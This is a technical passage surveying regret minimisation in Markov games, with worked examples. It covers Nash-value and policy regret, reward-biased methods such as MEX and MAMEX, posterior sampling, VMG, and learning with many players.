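Empirical Nash-value regret is the sum of $V_1^{\mathrm{emp}}(s_1)-V_1^{\mu^k,\nu^k}(s_1)$ over the episodes. It is never smaller than value regret, and it equals external regret if the opponent uses a single policy. In matching pennies against an opponent who always shows heads, the empirical value is 1, because the learner could match every time. If the opponent shows tails in even one episode, the empirical value drops to 1/2, the ordinary value of the game. Empirical Nash-value regret is therefore a much stricter benchmark than value regret against a steady opponent, but sometimes no stricter against one who deviates only briefly.

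The algorithm in that paper divides the visits to each state into epochs and restarts the state's bandit algorithm at the start of each one. A further layer of restarts adjusts the epoch lengths to how much the opponent changes. The regret grows at most like

$$\min\big\{\sqrt K+(CK)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{LK}\big\},$$

where $C$ measures the variation in the opponent's policies and $L$ counts its policy switches. For a fixed opponent $C=0$, so the rate is $\sqrt K$. In the worst case $C$ is of order $K$ and the rate is again $K^{2/3}$.

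### Value estimates that lag behind the opponent

The same four authors later closed the gap in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026). They first explain why methods with a separate learner at each state get no better than $K^{2/3}$ regret. They state the problem in terms of losses, which the learner tries to minimize.

In their example, the learner reaches the same second-step state in every episode and has only one action there. Over a million episodes, the opponent causes a loss of 0 in the first 990,000 and 1 in the last 10,000, so the running average rises only from 0 to 0.01. In those last 10,000 episodes, the estimates passed to the first-step learner add up to about 50, while the actual losses add up to 10,000. In general, the discrepancy over $K$ episodes is of order $K^{2/3}$.

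Forgetting old data faster reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier. If the effective memory is $W$ episodes, slow adaptation adds about $W$ to the regret and repeated relearning adds about $K/\sqrt W$. The best compromise is $W=K^{2/3}$, which makes both terms about $K^{2/3}$. Epoch-based learning whose epochs grow by a fixed factor provably cannot avoid regret of this order, even in two-step games where the opponent changes its policy at most once.

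Their new algorithm, which they developed with help from OpenAI's GPT-6, compares complete tables of values. Each candidate table $v$ predicts the remaining loss at every state after the first step. The algorithm gives the table a weight $w(v)$ and learns a separate action distribution $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s,v)$ for it at each state. To play, it mixes these distributions using local weights $q_h(v\mid s)$, which can differ from state to state:

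$$\mu_h(a\mid s)=\mathbb E_{v\sim q_h(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\pi_h(a\mid s,v)\big].$$

After the episode, the algorithm compares a table's prediction at each visited state with the observed loss plus the same table's prediction at the next state. If the prediction was too low, the table's weight tends to fall. Mirror descent, which adjusts probabilities gradually, updates the table weights and the action distributions together. A table with the true equilibrium values is not systematically penalized after the first step, because its equilibrium policy keeps the expected loss at or below the predicted level whatever the opponent does.

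The algorithm uses local weights to deal with the lag. If the learner optimistically follows whichever table predicts the smallest loss at the current state, the feedback never understates the expected loss of the learner's policy. But that table may have a tiny overall weight, which makes the feedback very noisy. The algorithm therefore chooses the local weights that minimise the sum of the understatement and the noise in the worst case over every set of transitions that an opponent might induce.

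With high probability, the empirical Nash-value regret is at most of order

$$H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK},$$

up to logarithms, where $S$ now counts the states at all steps together. This is the first bound of order $\sqrt K$ for hidden actions that holds against every opponent. Appel and Kosoy had obtained the same rate in 2025, but against a weaker benchmark in which the opponent sees the learner's action before replying. In matching pennies this lowers the benchmark from 1/2 to 0.

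The better rate matters only in very long runs. If there are $S'$ states at each step, then $S=HS'$, and the new bound is below V-OL's once $K$ exceeds about $H^3S'^4A$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10 steps, 100 states per step and 10 actions, this threshold is a trillion episodes. However, the new bound also covers a more demanding benchmark.

The result is for the tabular setting, and the algorithm is computationally inefficient. With 1,000 episodes and ten states after the first step, it must maintain more than $10^{30}$ tables. Unlike confidence-set methods, it reweights the candidates and never rules any out. The learner cannot tell from past data which transitions it will face next, because the opponent may have a hidden action that it has not yet used. No comparable result exists for general function classes.

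### Opponents that respond to the learner

External regret compares what the learner earned with what another policy would have earned against the same opponent policies. This comparison is misleading if the opponent reacts to the learner. Suppose two players can each share or grab, and the opponent copies whatever the learner did in the previous episode. The learner earns 0.6 if both share, 0.2 if both grab, 1 if only the learner grabs, and 0 if only the opponent grabs. A learner who always grabs soon earns 0.2 per episode. It has no external regret, because sharing with an opponent who grabs would earn 0. But if the learner had always shared, the opponent would have shared too, and the learner would have earned 0.6 per episode.

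Policy regret takes these reactions into account. Let $R_k(\mu^1,\dots,\mu^k)$ be the opponent's policy in episode $k$ after the learner has chosen $\mu^1,\dots,\mu^k$. For a class $\Pi$ of learner policies,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{pol}}(K)=\max_{\mu\in\Pi}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[V_1^{\mu,R_k(\mu,\dots,\mu)}(s_1)-V_1^{\mu^k,R_k(\mu^1,\dots,\mu^k)}(s_1)\Big].$$

The learner who always grabs has a policy regret of about $0.4K$. If the opponent always plays a best response to the current policy in a zero-sum game, and $\Pi$ contains an equilibrium policy, policy regret equals exploitability regret.

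Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, identify three barriers to low policy regret in games where the learner sees the opponent's actions:

- An opponent with unlimited memory can force regret linear in $K$. It can base its behaviour on the learner's first policy forever, so the learner cannot undo a bad start.
- A limited memory is not enough if the response rule changes over time. Even an opponent who ignores the learner and switches among a few policies can force regret exponential in $H$.
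- With a limited memory and a fixed response rule, regret can still be of order $\min\{K,|\Pi|\}$, because the opponent may react to each policy in an unrelated way. With 5 states, 5 steps and 2 actions there are $2^{25}$ deterministic Markov policies, about 34 million.

The third barrier remains even if the learner sees the opponent's policy after each episode, because this shows only how the opponent responded to the learner's policy that episode, not how it would respond to others.

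Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is consistent: if two learner policies agree at a given state and step, the opponent responds to both in the same way there. If the opponent also reacts only to the current policy, the learner has to estimate one response for each combination of step, state and learner action. In the example with 34 million policies, that is 50 responses. The assumption is plausible for an opponent with interests of its own, who gains little from reacting arbitrarily. But it excludes an opponent who changes its play at one state because of what the learner plans to do at another.

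The algorithm for this case, OPO-OMLE, is optimistic about both the game and the opponent. It adds a count-based bonus for uncertainty about the transitions and keeps a likelihood-based confidence set for each of the opponent's responses. It then plays the policy with the highest value that these estimates allow. If the learner has $A$ actions and the opponent has $B$, the leading term of the regret bound is of order $\sqrt{H^5SA^2BK}$.

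When an opponent remembers the learner's last $m$ policies, frequent switching increases regret because the opponent's response takes several episodes to settle after each switch. A second algorithm, APE-OVE, plays each exploratory policy for a long block of episodes and discards the data from the first $m-1$. It uses a few long epochs and eliminates poor policies only at the end of each one. The regret is still of order $\sqrt K$, but the bound contains a factor $1/\sqrt{d^\star}$, where $d^\star$ is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches a state and action. If $d^\star$ is one in 10,000, this factor is 100. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that some dependence on $d^\star$ is necessary but have no proof.

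Both algorithms rely on tables of states. In *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2025) extend the $\sqrt K$ rate to large problems that satisfy an Eluder-type condition. They say the key to this rate is learning how the opponent behaves.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) treats games in which each player sees only signals about the state. The algorithm keeps a confidence set of models, each describing both the game and the opponent's response rule. At the start of each epoch, it selects the most optimistic model in the set and plays the best policy under that model. It keeps this policy for at most $2^e$ episodes in epoch $e$, and stops early if the data refute the model. Without this test, the algorithm could play the same policy for about a million episodes in epoch 20, even if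 the first few hundred had already shown that the model was wrong.

For an opponent with memory $m$, the policy regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{H\beta d_EK}+mH\log K,$$

up to logarithmic factors in the first term. Here $\beta$ is the width of the likelihood confidence set and $d_E$ adds an Eluder dimension for errors about the game to one for errors about the opponent. Short sequences of signals must reveal differences between models of the game, and the opponent's response must vary smoothly with the learner's policy as it appears from the opponent's side. Arora also proves a lower bound of order $\sqrt{d_EK}$, which applies even if the signals reveal the state and the opponent never reacts.

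## Reward-biased estimates and posterior sampling

With a general function class, it is difficult to search a confidence set for the candidate with the highest value, because the set has no convenient shape and changes in every episode. The learner can avoid this search by scoring every candidate and acting on the one with the highest score. The score favors optimistic candidates by rising with the value they predict, and it falls with their errors on past data.

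### From Kumar and Becker to MEX

Kumar and Becker proposed a score of this kind in 1982, for a single learner who controls a Markov chain with unknown parameters. A learner who always acts on the maximum-likelihood model may never try actions that the model undervalues, so Kumar and Becker biased the estimate towards models in which the best policy receives more reward. Their algorithm estimates the model and optimises the policy in separate steps, and they proved only that it converges in the limit. Between 2020 and 2022, other researchers derived guarantees for similar methods in bandit problems, tabular Markov decision processes and linear control.

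*Maximize to Explore* extends the idea to general function classes and gives regret bounds for a finite number of episodes. Let $E^k(f)=\sum_h\Delta_h(f)$ be the total excess of candidate $f$ on the data from the first $k-1$ episodes, where $\Delta_h$ is the corrected squared Bellman loss that GOLF uses in its test. The algorithm, MEX, acts on

$$f^k=\arg\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\big\{V_{f,1}(s_1)-\eta\,E^k(f)\big\}.$$

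If the candidates are transition models, the negative log-likelihood of the observed transitions replaces $E^k$. The weight $\eta$ determines how much the data count. With a very large $\eta$, MEX fits the data and acts greedily, as an ordinary actor-critic method does. With $\eta=0$, it ignores the data and picks the candidate with the highest value.

### A softened confidence set

The true value function $Q^\star$ is one of the candidates, so the winner must score at least as well as $Q^\star$ does. Rearranging this inequality gives

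$$E^k(f^k)-E^k(Q^\star)\;\le\;\frac{V_{f^k,1}(s_1)-V_1^\star(s_1)}{\eta}.$$

A confidence set allows every candidate the same excess loss, $\beta$, while MEX allows an excess loss proportional to how far the candidate's value exceeds the true value.

In the earlier one-step game, row 1 pays 0.5 against column 1 and 0 against column 2, and row 2 always pays 0.4. A wrong candidate that assigns 0.6 to row 1 against column 2 gives the game a value of 0.5 instead of 0.4. With $\eta=0.01$, the true function scores higher than this candidate once the candidate's excess loss passes $0.1/0.01=10$. Each episode in which an exploiter plays column 2 adds 0.36 to the excess, so the max-player abandons the candidate after 28 such episodes, the same number as with a confidence set of threshold 10.

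The two methods differ on the candidate that misleads the exploiter by assigning 0.1 instead of 0.4 to row 2 against column 2. Its error in value is 0.3, so its allowance is 30. The exploiter needs 334 episodes to abandon this candidate, compared with 112 under the fixed threshold.

Since $\eta$ is of order $1/\sqrt K$, the allowance can be as large as order $\sqrt K$. A confidence set with a threshold that wide would only guarantee regret of order $K^{3/4}$. MEX still achieves $\sqrt K$, because a candidate with a large excess can win only if it also predicts a much higher value. For a single learner, the proof splits the regret of episode $k$ into two parts:

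$$V_1^\star-V_1^{\pi^k}=\big[V_1^\star-V_{f^k,1}\big]+\big[V_{f^k,1}-V_1^{\pi^k}\big].$$

Let $T_k$ be the sum of the squared residuals of $f^k$ over past episodes. The usual concentration argument shows that the excess of $f^k$ is larger than that of $Q^\star$ by at least a multiple of $T_k$, up to an error of order $\beta$. (Here $\beta$ is of order $H\log(HK/\delta)+\log|\mathcal F|$, since $E^k$ adds up all the steps.) The first bracket is therefore at most $-c\eta T_k+c\eta\beta$ for some constant $c$. A decoupling coefficient $D$ bounds the sum of the second brackets by $c\eta\sum_kT_k+D/(4c\eta)$ plus smaller terms. When we add the two bounds, the training errors cancel:

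$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)\;\le\;c\,\eta\,\beta K+\frac{D}{4c\,\eta}+\text{smaller terms}.$$

Setting $\eta=\sqrt{D/(\beta K)}$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{D\beta K}$. With $D=20$, $\beta=30$ and 10,000 episodes, this weight is about 0.008.

The learner needs to know $K$ and a bound on $D$ to set $\eta$ this way, but missing the best value by a factor of ten in either direction increases the sum of the two main terms only about fivefold. MEX also avoids the risk of permanently eliminating $Q^\star$, which a confidence set runs when its threshold is too small, because MEX never eliminates any candidate.

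The weight resembles a Lagrange multiplier, which replaces a constraint such as "excess at most $\beta$" with a penalty per unit of excess. However, *Maximize to Explore* notes that a Lagrangian method would have to readjust the multiplier to the data in an inner loop, while MEX fixes $\eta$ before the first episode. *Exploration from a Primal-Dual Lens* (2025) interprets optimism through primal-dual optimisation, again for a single learner. It derives an actor-critic method whose single objective favours value and policy estimates that agree with the data and predict high values. The method has near-optimal regret when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and the guarantee extends to general classes under further assumptions.

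### Two objectives for a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game the max-player can use the MEX objective with the value of the game as $V_{f,1}(s_1)$, but it still needs an exploiter. The two-player version, MEX-MG, first chooses $f^k$ and the max-player's policy $\mu^k=\mu_{f^k}$ in this way. It then solves a second problem for the min-player,

$$g^k=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal F}\big\{V_{g,1}^{\mu^k}(s_1)+\eta\,E^{k,\mu^k}(g)\big\},$$

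where $E^{k,\mu^k}$ is the total excess when the targets contain the value of $\mu^k$ against its worst reply. The min-player follows the worst reply to $\mu^k$ under $g^k$. If the candidates are models, both players use the same likelihood, and their choices differ only because one favours high values and the other low ones.

The proof applies the single-learner argument twice, once to the max-player's estimate and once to the exploiter's. The exploitability regret is again of order $\sqrt{D\beta K}$, where the coefficient $D$ covers both kinds of residual. For value functions, the assumptions are essentially those of GOLF with Exploiter.

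### Sampling a candidate instead of maximising

In posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, the learner draws a candidate at random, giving more probability to those with better scores. The method is appealing partly because, in experiments with bandits and single learners, it has often outperformed optimistic algorithms, which can explore too much in typical problems. Wei Xiong and colleagues developed a version for zero-sum games with general value classes.

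The learner starts from a prior $p_0$ over functions at each step. With $\mathcal L_h$ for the squared Bellman loss, it draws the max-player's candidate with probability

$$p(f\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;e^{\lambda V_{f,1}(s_1)}\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{p_0(f_h)\,e^{-\xi\mathcal L_h(f_h,f_{h+1})}}{\mathbb E_{g\sim p_0}\big[e^{-\xi\mathcal L_h(g,f_{h+1})}\big]}.$$

The weight $\xi$ controls how quickly the data reduce the probability of a poorly fitting candidate. The denominator measures how well functions drawn from the prior fit the same targets. Dividing by it removes the variance of the next state, much as GOLF does by subtracting the best fit. The denominator is also why the analysis needs completeness.

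The factor $e^{\lambda V_{f,1}(s_1)}$ is an optimistic prior, which makes candidates with a high initial value more likely before any data arrive. Taking logarithms shows that if the prior is otherwise uniform and the best fit replaces the average in the denominator, the most probable candidate is the one that MEX would choose with weight $\eta=\xi/\lambda$.

The booster, which has the exploiter's role, draws its own candidate $g$ from a posterior with the opposite bias, $e^{-\lambda V_{g,1}^{\mu^k}(s_1)}$. The losses in this posterior evaluate $\mu^k$ against its worst reply. The booster then plays the worst reply to $\mu^k$ under $g$.

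Wei Xiong and colleagues set $\xi=0.1$ and $\lambda=\sqrt{K\log|\mathcal F|/D}$ for a finite class with total reward at most 1. With 10,000 episodes, $\log|\mathcal F|=30$ and $D=20$, $\lambda$ is about 122. The wrong candidate in the one-step game above overstates the value by 0.1, so under a uniform prior it starts out $e^{12.2}$ (about 200,000) times as likely as the true function. Each visit to row 1 and column 2 multiplies these odds by $e^{-0.036}$. The two candidates are equally likely after about 340 visits, and the true function is about 100 times as likely after 470.

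Optimism survives here only as a tendency. For a sampled candidate $f^k$ with Nash residuals $\delta_h^k$,

$$V_1^\star-V_1^{\pi^k}\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^k}\big[\delta_h^k(s_h,a_h,b_h)\big]+\big[V_1^\star-V_{f^k,1}\big](s_1).$$

In a confidence-set algorithm, with high probability, the last bracket is at most zero in every episode. A sampled candidate may underestimate the game's value, which makes the bracket positive. The optimistic prior makes such draws rarer, and the proof shows that their average contribution to the regret is small enough. The booster's prior does the same for draws that overestimate the worst-case value of $\mu^k$. Wei Xiong and colleagues cite coauthor Tong Zhang's argument that in contextual bandits a sampler needs such an optimistic term to achieve optimal regret in every fixed problem.

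The expected exploitability regret for a finite class is of order

$$\sqrt{DK\log|\mathcal F|}+D.$$

This bound holds for any fixed game that satisfies the assumptions. The bound for an earlier posterior-sampling algorithm, which handles games that never restart, covers only the average regret over games drawn from the prior. But the new bound is weaker than the guarantee for GOLF with Exploiter, because it limits the expected regret rather than holding with high probability. Wei Xiong and colleagues say that drawing from the posterior may not be computationally efficient.

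In linear games with rewards of at most 1 per step, the sampling bound is of order $dH^2\sqrt K$. It improves on OMNI-VI's bound by a factor of $\sqrt d$ because the prior is optimistic only about the initial state. *Maximize to Explore* states a bound of order $dH^{3/2}\sqrt K$ for the same games. The bounds differ because *Maximize to Explore* bounds the coefficient $D$ by order $d$, while Wei Xiong and colleagues bound it by order $dH$, although both definitions of $D$ add up errors over the steps.

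The smaller value appears to be too low. Suppose a game consists of $H$ separate choices among $d$ actions, and every candidate the learner tries has the same error at each step. The prediction error is then $H$ times as large as for a single step, but the square root of the total training error is only $\sqrt H$ times as large. To make up the difference, the coefficient must be of order $dH$. With that value, the MEX bound also becomes $dH^2\sqrt K$.

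### Why general-sum games have no single optimistic value

The MEX objective requires each candidate to determine one number, $V_{f,1}(s_1)$, and a policy that achieves it. For a single learner, this number is the optimal value, and in a zero-sum game it is the value of the game. In a general-sum game, however, each player has its own value function, and a candidate can have several equilibria with different payoffs.

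The earlier game of sharing and grabbing shows what goes wrong. The entries below are the true payoffs, with player 1's first.

| | Player 2 shares | Player 2 grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shares** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 grabs** | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Grabbing is always better for each player, so the only equilibrium is for both to grab. Suppose a candidate is correct except that it assigns a payoff of 0.5 instead of 1 to a player who grabs alone. Under this candidate, "both share" (0.6 each) and "both grab" (0.2 each) are both equilibria, so the candidate alone does not determine what the players should do or expect.

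We could try to restore a single objective by choosing the candidate and equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The players would then act on the wrong candidate and share. Each would receive the predicted 0.6, so they would never find the error, although either could gain 0.4 by grabbing. Regret summed over both players would grow by 0.8 per episode. Optimism about the equilibrium payoff does not help because regret depends on what a player could earn by deviating, which the wrong candidate underestimates.

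### MAMEX: an optimistic payoff for every joint policy

Nuoya Xiong and colleagues therefore apply the MEX objective to each joint policy separately. Their algorithm, MAMEX (Multi-Agent Maximize-to-Explore), treats the Markov game as a normal-form game, in which each player makes one choice at the start. Player $i$ chooses a pure policy from a set $\Pi_i$, such as the set of all its deterministic Markov policies. A pure joint policy consists of one pure policy for each player, and $\Pi$ is the set of all pure joint policies. MAMEX performs three steps in each episode.

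1. For each player $i$ and each $\pi\in\Pi$, the learner computes an optimistic payoff from player $i$'s class $\mathcal F^{(i)}$:
$$\overline V_i^k(\pi)=\max_{f\in\mathcal F^{(i)}}\big\{V_{i,f}^{\pi}(s_1)-\eta\,L_i^k(f,\pi)\big\}.$$
2. It computes an equilibrium $\pi^k$ of the normal-form game with these payoffs. This can be a Nash equilibrium, a CCE or a CE, depending on what the user wants to learn.
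3. It draws one pure joint policy from $\pi^k$, and the players follow it for an episode.

The loss $L_i^k(f,\pi)$ is the corrected squared Bellman loss for player $i$'s rewards and the joint policy $\pi$. In the model-based version, the loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is the same for every player and policy. With one player, the equilibrium is the policy with the highest optimistic payoff, so the algorithm maximises over both policies and candidates, which reduces it to MEX.

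In the sharing game, MAMEX estimates the payoff for grabbing alone separately from the other payoffs. Before anyone has tried grabbing alone, its optimistic estimate is 1, so sharing is not an equilibrium of the estimated game. Both players grab from the first episode and have no regret. The wrong candidate stays in the class, but it does no harm because the true function gives the higher estimate for grabbing alone.

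The regret proof follows the same steps for every player. The true function competes in the maximum, so the optimistic payoff of a deviation is at least its true payoff minus a small penalty. By the definition of equilibrium, no deviation has a higher optimistic payoff than $\pi^k$ does. If $f_\pi$ is the maximiser for $\pi$, the most that player $i$ could gain by deviating is then at most

$$\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\pi^k}\big[V_{i,f_\pi}^{\pi}-V_i^{\pi}-\eta\,L_i^k(f_\pi,\pi)\big]+\eta\cdot(\text{loss of the true function}).$$

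The decoupling coefficient bounds the prediction error $V_{i,f_\pi}^{\pi}-V_i^{\pi}$, and the loss term cancels the training error as in MEX.

With $\eta=4/\sqrt K$, at least 16 episodes and a total reward of at most 1, the main theorem (Theorem 4.1) states that the regret summed over players is at most of order

$$nH\Upsilon\sqrt K+nD\sqrt K+nDH,$$

up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $D$ is the general-sum decoupling coefficient. The term $\Upsilon$ measures how hard it is to estimate the truth from data. It equals

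$$\Upsilon=\log\frac{\max_i\mathcal N(\mathcal F^{(i)})\cdot|\Pi|}{\delta}\quad\text{for value functions,}\qquad\Upsilon=\log\frac{\mathcal B(\mathcal F)}{\delta}\quad\text{for models,}$$

where $\mathcal N$ and $\mathcal B$ are the covering and bracketing numbers at scale $1/K$. The same bound holds for all three equilibria. Nuoya Xiong and colleagues believe that the value-based version is the first algorithm of its kind to learn all of them in general-sum games with general function classes.

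To get a CCE or a CE from the regret bound, the learner can output a uniform mixture of the $K$ policies. A Nash equilibrium must be a product policy, but a mixture of product policies is usually correlated, so the players should instead draw one of the $K$ policies in advance and all follow it.

### The price of evaluating every policy

The value-based bound contains $\log|\Pi|$ because the right value function depends on the joint policy, so the error bounds have to hold for every policy at once. In a tabular game with $S$ states, player $i$ has $A_i^{HS}$ deterministic Markov policies, since it chooses one of $A_i$ actions at each of $HS$ combinations of step and state. Hence

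$$\log|\Pi|=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log A_i^{HS}=HS\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log A_i.$$

For two players with 10 actions each, 100 states and 10 steps, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 4,600. It doubles when the number of states doubles, however small the class of value functions is. The first term of the regret bound is proportional to $\Upsilon$, so once $\log|\Pi|$ dominates $\Upsilon$, doubling the number of states quadruples the number of episodes the bound requires.

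A restricted policy class can remove this dependence. In a log-linear class, player $i$'s probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $\exp(\vartheta^\top\psi(s,a))$, where $\psi$ is a known feature vector and $\vartheta$ has $d_\pi$ adjustable weights. A fine grid of weights gives a finite covering whose logarithm is of order $nd_\pi$, up to logarithmic factors. For a complete linear value class with $d$ features, the regret of MAMEX is then of order

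$$(nd+n^2d_\pi)H\sqrt K+ndH^2,$$

which does not depend on the number of states. In exchange, as with AOVE, the guarantee covers only deviations within the policy class.

The model-based bound has no $\log|\Pi|$ term because one correct model predicts the next state under every policy. But even the model-based version needs an optimistic payoff for each pure joint policy, and the tabular example above has $10^{2000}$ such policies.

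### VMG: bias towards profitable deviations

A more direct way to use models is to look for one in which some player would want to leave the current equilibrium. This is the approach of VMG (Value-incentivized Markov Game solver), which Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivize without Bonus*, designed for games with any number of players. It keeps a single model for all of them. In round $k$ it computes an equilibrium $\pi^k$ of the previous model $M_{k-1}$, either a CCE or, in two-player zero-sum games, a Nash equilibrium. It then fits a new model,

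$$M_k=\arg\min_{M}\Big\{-\sum\log P_h^{M}(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}V_{i,M}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}^k}(s_1)\Big\},$$

where the first sum runs over all past transitions and $V_{i,M}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}^k}$ is the most that player $i$ could earn in model $M$ if the others kept to $\pi^k$. No player can gain by deviating from $\pi^k$ in the old model. The second sum favours models with more rewarding deviations, unless the data contradict them. Its weight $\alpha$ corresponds to $1/\eta$ in MEX and grows like $\sqrt K$.

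The learner next computes each player $i$'s best response to $\pi_{-i}^k$ in the new model and collects $n+1$ episodes. In one episode, all players follow $\pi^k$. In each of the other $n$, a different player switches to its best response while the rest follow $\pi^k$.

Suppose that the players in the sharing game know the reward in every state but not where grabbing alone leads, and that the current model assigns grabbing alone a payoff of 0.5. The equilibrium of this model might be for both players to share. The best response to sharing earns 0.6 under this model and 1 under the true model. Nobody has grabbed alone yet, so the two models fit the data equally well and the bias selects the true one. The players then run three episodes: both share, only player 1 grabs, and only player 2 grabs. The last two episodes provide evidence against the wrong model, and in the next round both players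 grab.

VMG treats the players symmetrically, whereas MEX-MG needs two candidates per episode and covers only the max-player's regret. The first objective in MEX-MG also contains the value of a whole zero-sum game. The bias in VMG contains only best-response values, and each is the optimal value of an ordinary Markov decision process because the other players' policies are fixed. With one player, the bias becomes the optimal value, as in MEX. In a zero-sum game, the best-response values add up to the two players' combined exploitability in the candidate model.

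The regret proof for zero-sum matrix games involves two models, because the equilibrium comes from the old one and the deviations from the new one. The fit and its bias limit how far the new model can understate the gains from deviating. The remaining regret comes from the errors of both models on the deviating policies. The players run these policies, so the data reduce those errors. Another term measures how profitable the deviations are in the old model, and it is never positive because $\pi^k$ is an equilibrium of that model.

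For Markov games, Yang and colleagues prove a bound when the kernel is a linear mixture, meaning a weighted combination of $d$ known kernels with unknown weights. With rewards of at most 1 per step, the regret over $K$ rounds is of order

$$d\sqrt{H^3K}$$

up to logarithmic factors. One of these factors is the square root of a sum that contains $\log S$. Even with $2^{100}$ states, $\log S$ is only about 69.

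The bound averages regret over the players and includes only the equilibrium policies $\pi^k$, not the $n$ deviating episodes in each round. It implies that about $nd^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough for the average gain from deviating to be at most $\varepsilon$. In a game with ten players, an average of 0.01 still allows one player to gain 0.1. To ensure that no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$, the average must be at most $\varepsilon/n$, which takes $n^2$ times as many episodes.

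VMG can run with any class of transition models, including neural networks, but Yang and colleagues have no regret bound beyond linear mixtures. They leave general model classes to future work, along with a version for value functions and one in which each player has its own function class.

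## Many players and the cost of joint actions

Ten players with five actions each have $5^{10}$ joint actions, about 9.8 million, but only 50 individual actions. An eleventh player adds five individual actions and multiplies the number of joint actions by five. The regret bounds for MAMEX and VMG contain only polynomial factors of the number of players $n$. However, both algorithms learn functions or models of the joint action, and the complexity of the function or model class can grow exponentially with $n$. In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) look for algorithms that avoid this growth even when there are too many states to tabulate.

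In this section, rewards are at most 1 per step, and $A$ is the largest number of actions any player has. Bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors except where shown.

### How a joint-action class inherits the growth

A table of joint-action values has $S\prod_iA_i$ entries per step, and its Eluder dimension is of the same order. A class defined on joint actions can be much smaller if its features share information across those actions. For example, if ten players have five actions each, and each player's reward is a sum of ten terms, one for each player's action, then 50 features describe that reward exactly. But whoever designs the features must know in advance how the players' actions combine.

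Chen and colleagues show how much the choice matters in tabular games with a simulator. The plug-in method samples every state and joint action equally often, then solves the estimated game. In Q-FTRL, each player learns about its own actions while the others follow their current policies, so most samples come from joint actions the players are likely to use. The last column gives the factor that depends on how many actions each player has, calculated for ten players with five actions each.

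| Method | Equilibrium | Samples | Action factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | Nash or CCE | $H^4S\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 9,765,625 |
| Q-FTRL | CCE | $H^4S\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 50 |

V-learning, the self-play counterpart of V-OL, also avoids the product of the players' action counts, and it needs no simulator. It runs a separate bandit algorithm for each player at each state and finds a CCE in about $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, but it requires few enough states to visit each one many times.

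### Why a CCE is easier to find than a Nash equilibrium

Suppose a game has one state and one step, and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Each player runs exponential weights, which raises the probability of actions that would have done well so far. After $T$ rounds, a player with five actions has regret of at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\log 5}$ against its best fixed action, whatever the other players did. About 80 rounds are enough to bring the average regret down to 0.1.

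A mediator now picks one of the 80 rounds at random and tells the players to repeat their policies from that round. The most a player could gain by committing to a single action equals that player's average regret, so the mixture is a 0.1-approximate CCE. The number of rounds does not depend on $n$. In each round, the players estimate only 50 payoffs, one for each individual action against the others' current policies.

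The same procedure does not give a Nash equilibrium, because the mediator's choice of round correlates the players' policies. Averaging each player's policies separately removes the correlation, but the equilibrium guarantee then no longer holds.

Checking whether given independent policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium is easy, since each player can try its five actions against the others. Finding such policies is much harder. Wang and colleagues cite a lower bound by Aviad Rubinstein, which shows that learning a Nash equilibrium in general-sum games takes a number of samples exponential in $n$. This data requirement is separate from the difficulty of computing an equilibrium of a known game.

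### One function class per player

With independent function approximation, each player models only the value of its own actions and averages over what the others do. When the players randomise independently, player $i$'s marginal Q-function is

$$Q_{i,h}^{\pi}(s,a_i)=\mathbb E_{\mathbf a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i,h}(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf a)+(P_hV_{i,h+1}^{\pi})(s,\mathbf a)\Big].$$

In the linear version, this function equals $\phi_i(s,a_i)^\top\theta$, where $\phi_i$ consists of $d$ known features of the state and the player's own action. The tabular case requires $SA_i$ features for player $i$ instead of $S\prod_jA_j$. Cui, Zhang and Du (2023) proposed this model in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* at the same time as Wang and colleagues.

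One example is a congestion game, in which each player chooses a set of facilities, such as the roads on a route, and the reward from each facility depends on how many players use it. With 20 roads, there can be up to about a million routes. But once the other players' policies are fixed, each road has an expected reward, and the value of a route is the sum of the expected rewards of its roads, so 20 features are enough to represent the value of every route.

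The drawback is that the marginal Q-function changes whenever another player changes its policy. In the earlier game of sharing and grabbing, a player who grabs earns 1 if the other shares and 0.2 if the other grabs. Suppose player 2 shares for 100 episodes and then grabs for 100. Player 1's data on grabbing average 0.6, although grabbing is now worth only 0.2. A joint-action table would store the two payoffs separately, so both would stay correct.

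In longer games the regression targets also contain the estimated value of the next state, which changes as the players learn. A single learner can recompute its targets from old transitions. Recomputing them isn't enough with marginal Q-functions, because the other players' old policies also affected how often each next state followed player $i$'s action.

Completeness also requires player $i$'s class to contain the Bellman images that arise under the others' policies. Wang and colleagues show that requiring this for every Markov policy makes the game essentially tabular. Suppose the others' actions affect player $i$'s reward in $N$ states. For each of these states, we can choose two policies for the others that differ only in that state, and whose Bellman images therefore differ only in that state. The $N$ differences between these pairs of images are linearly independent, so the class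 needs at least $N$ features.

Wang and colleagues therefore require completeness only for linear argmax policies, which choose the action with the highest $\phi_i(s,a_i)^\top w$ for some weight vector $w$. Cui and colleagues require it for the policies their algorithm evaluates, which depend on the players' learning rule.

### Storing policies instead of data

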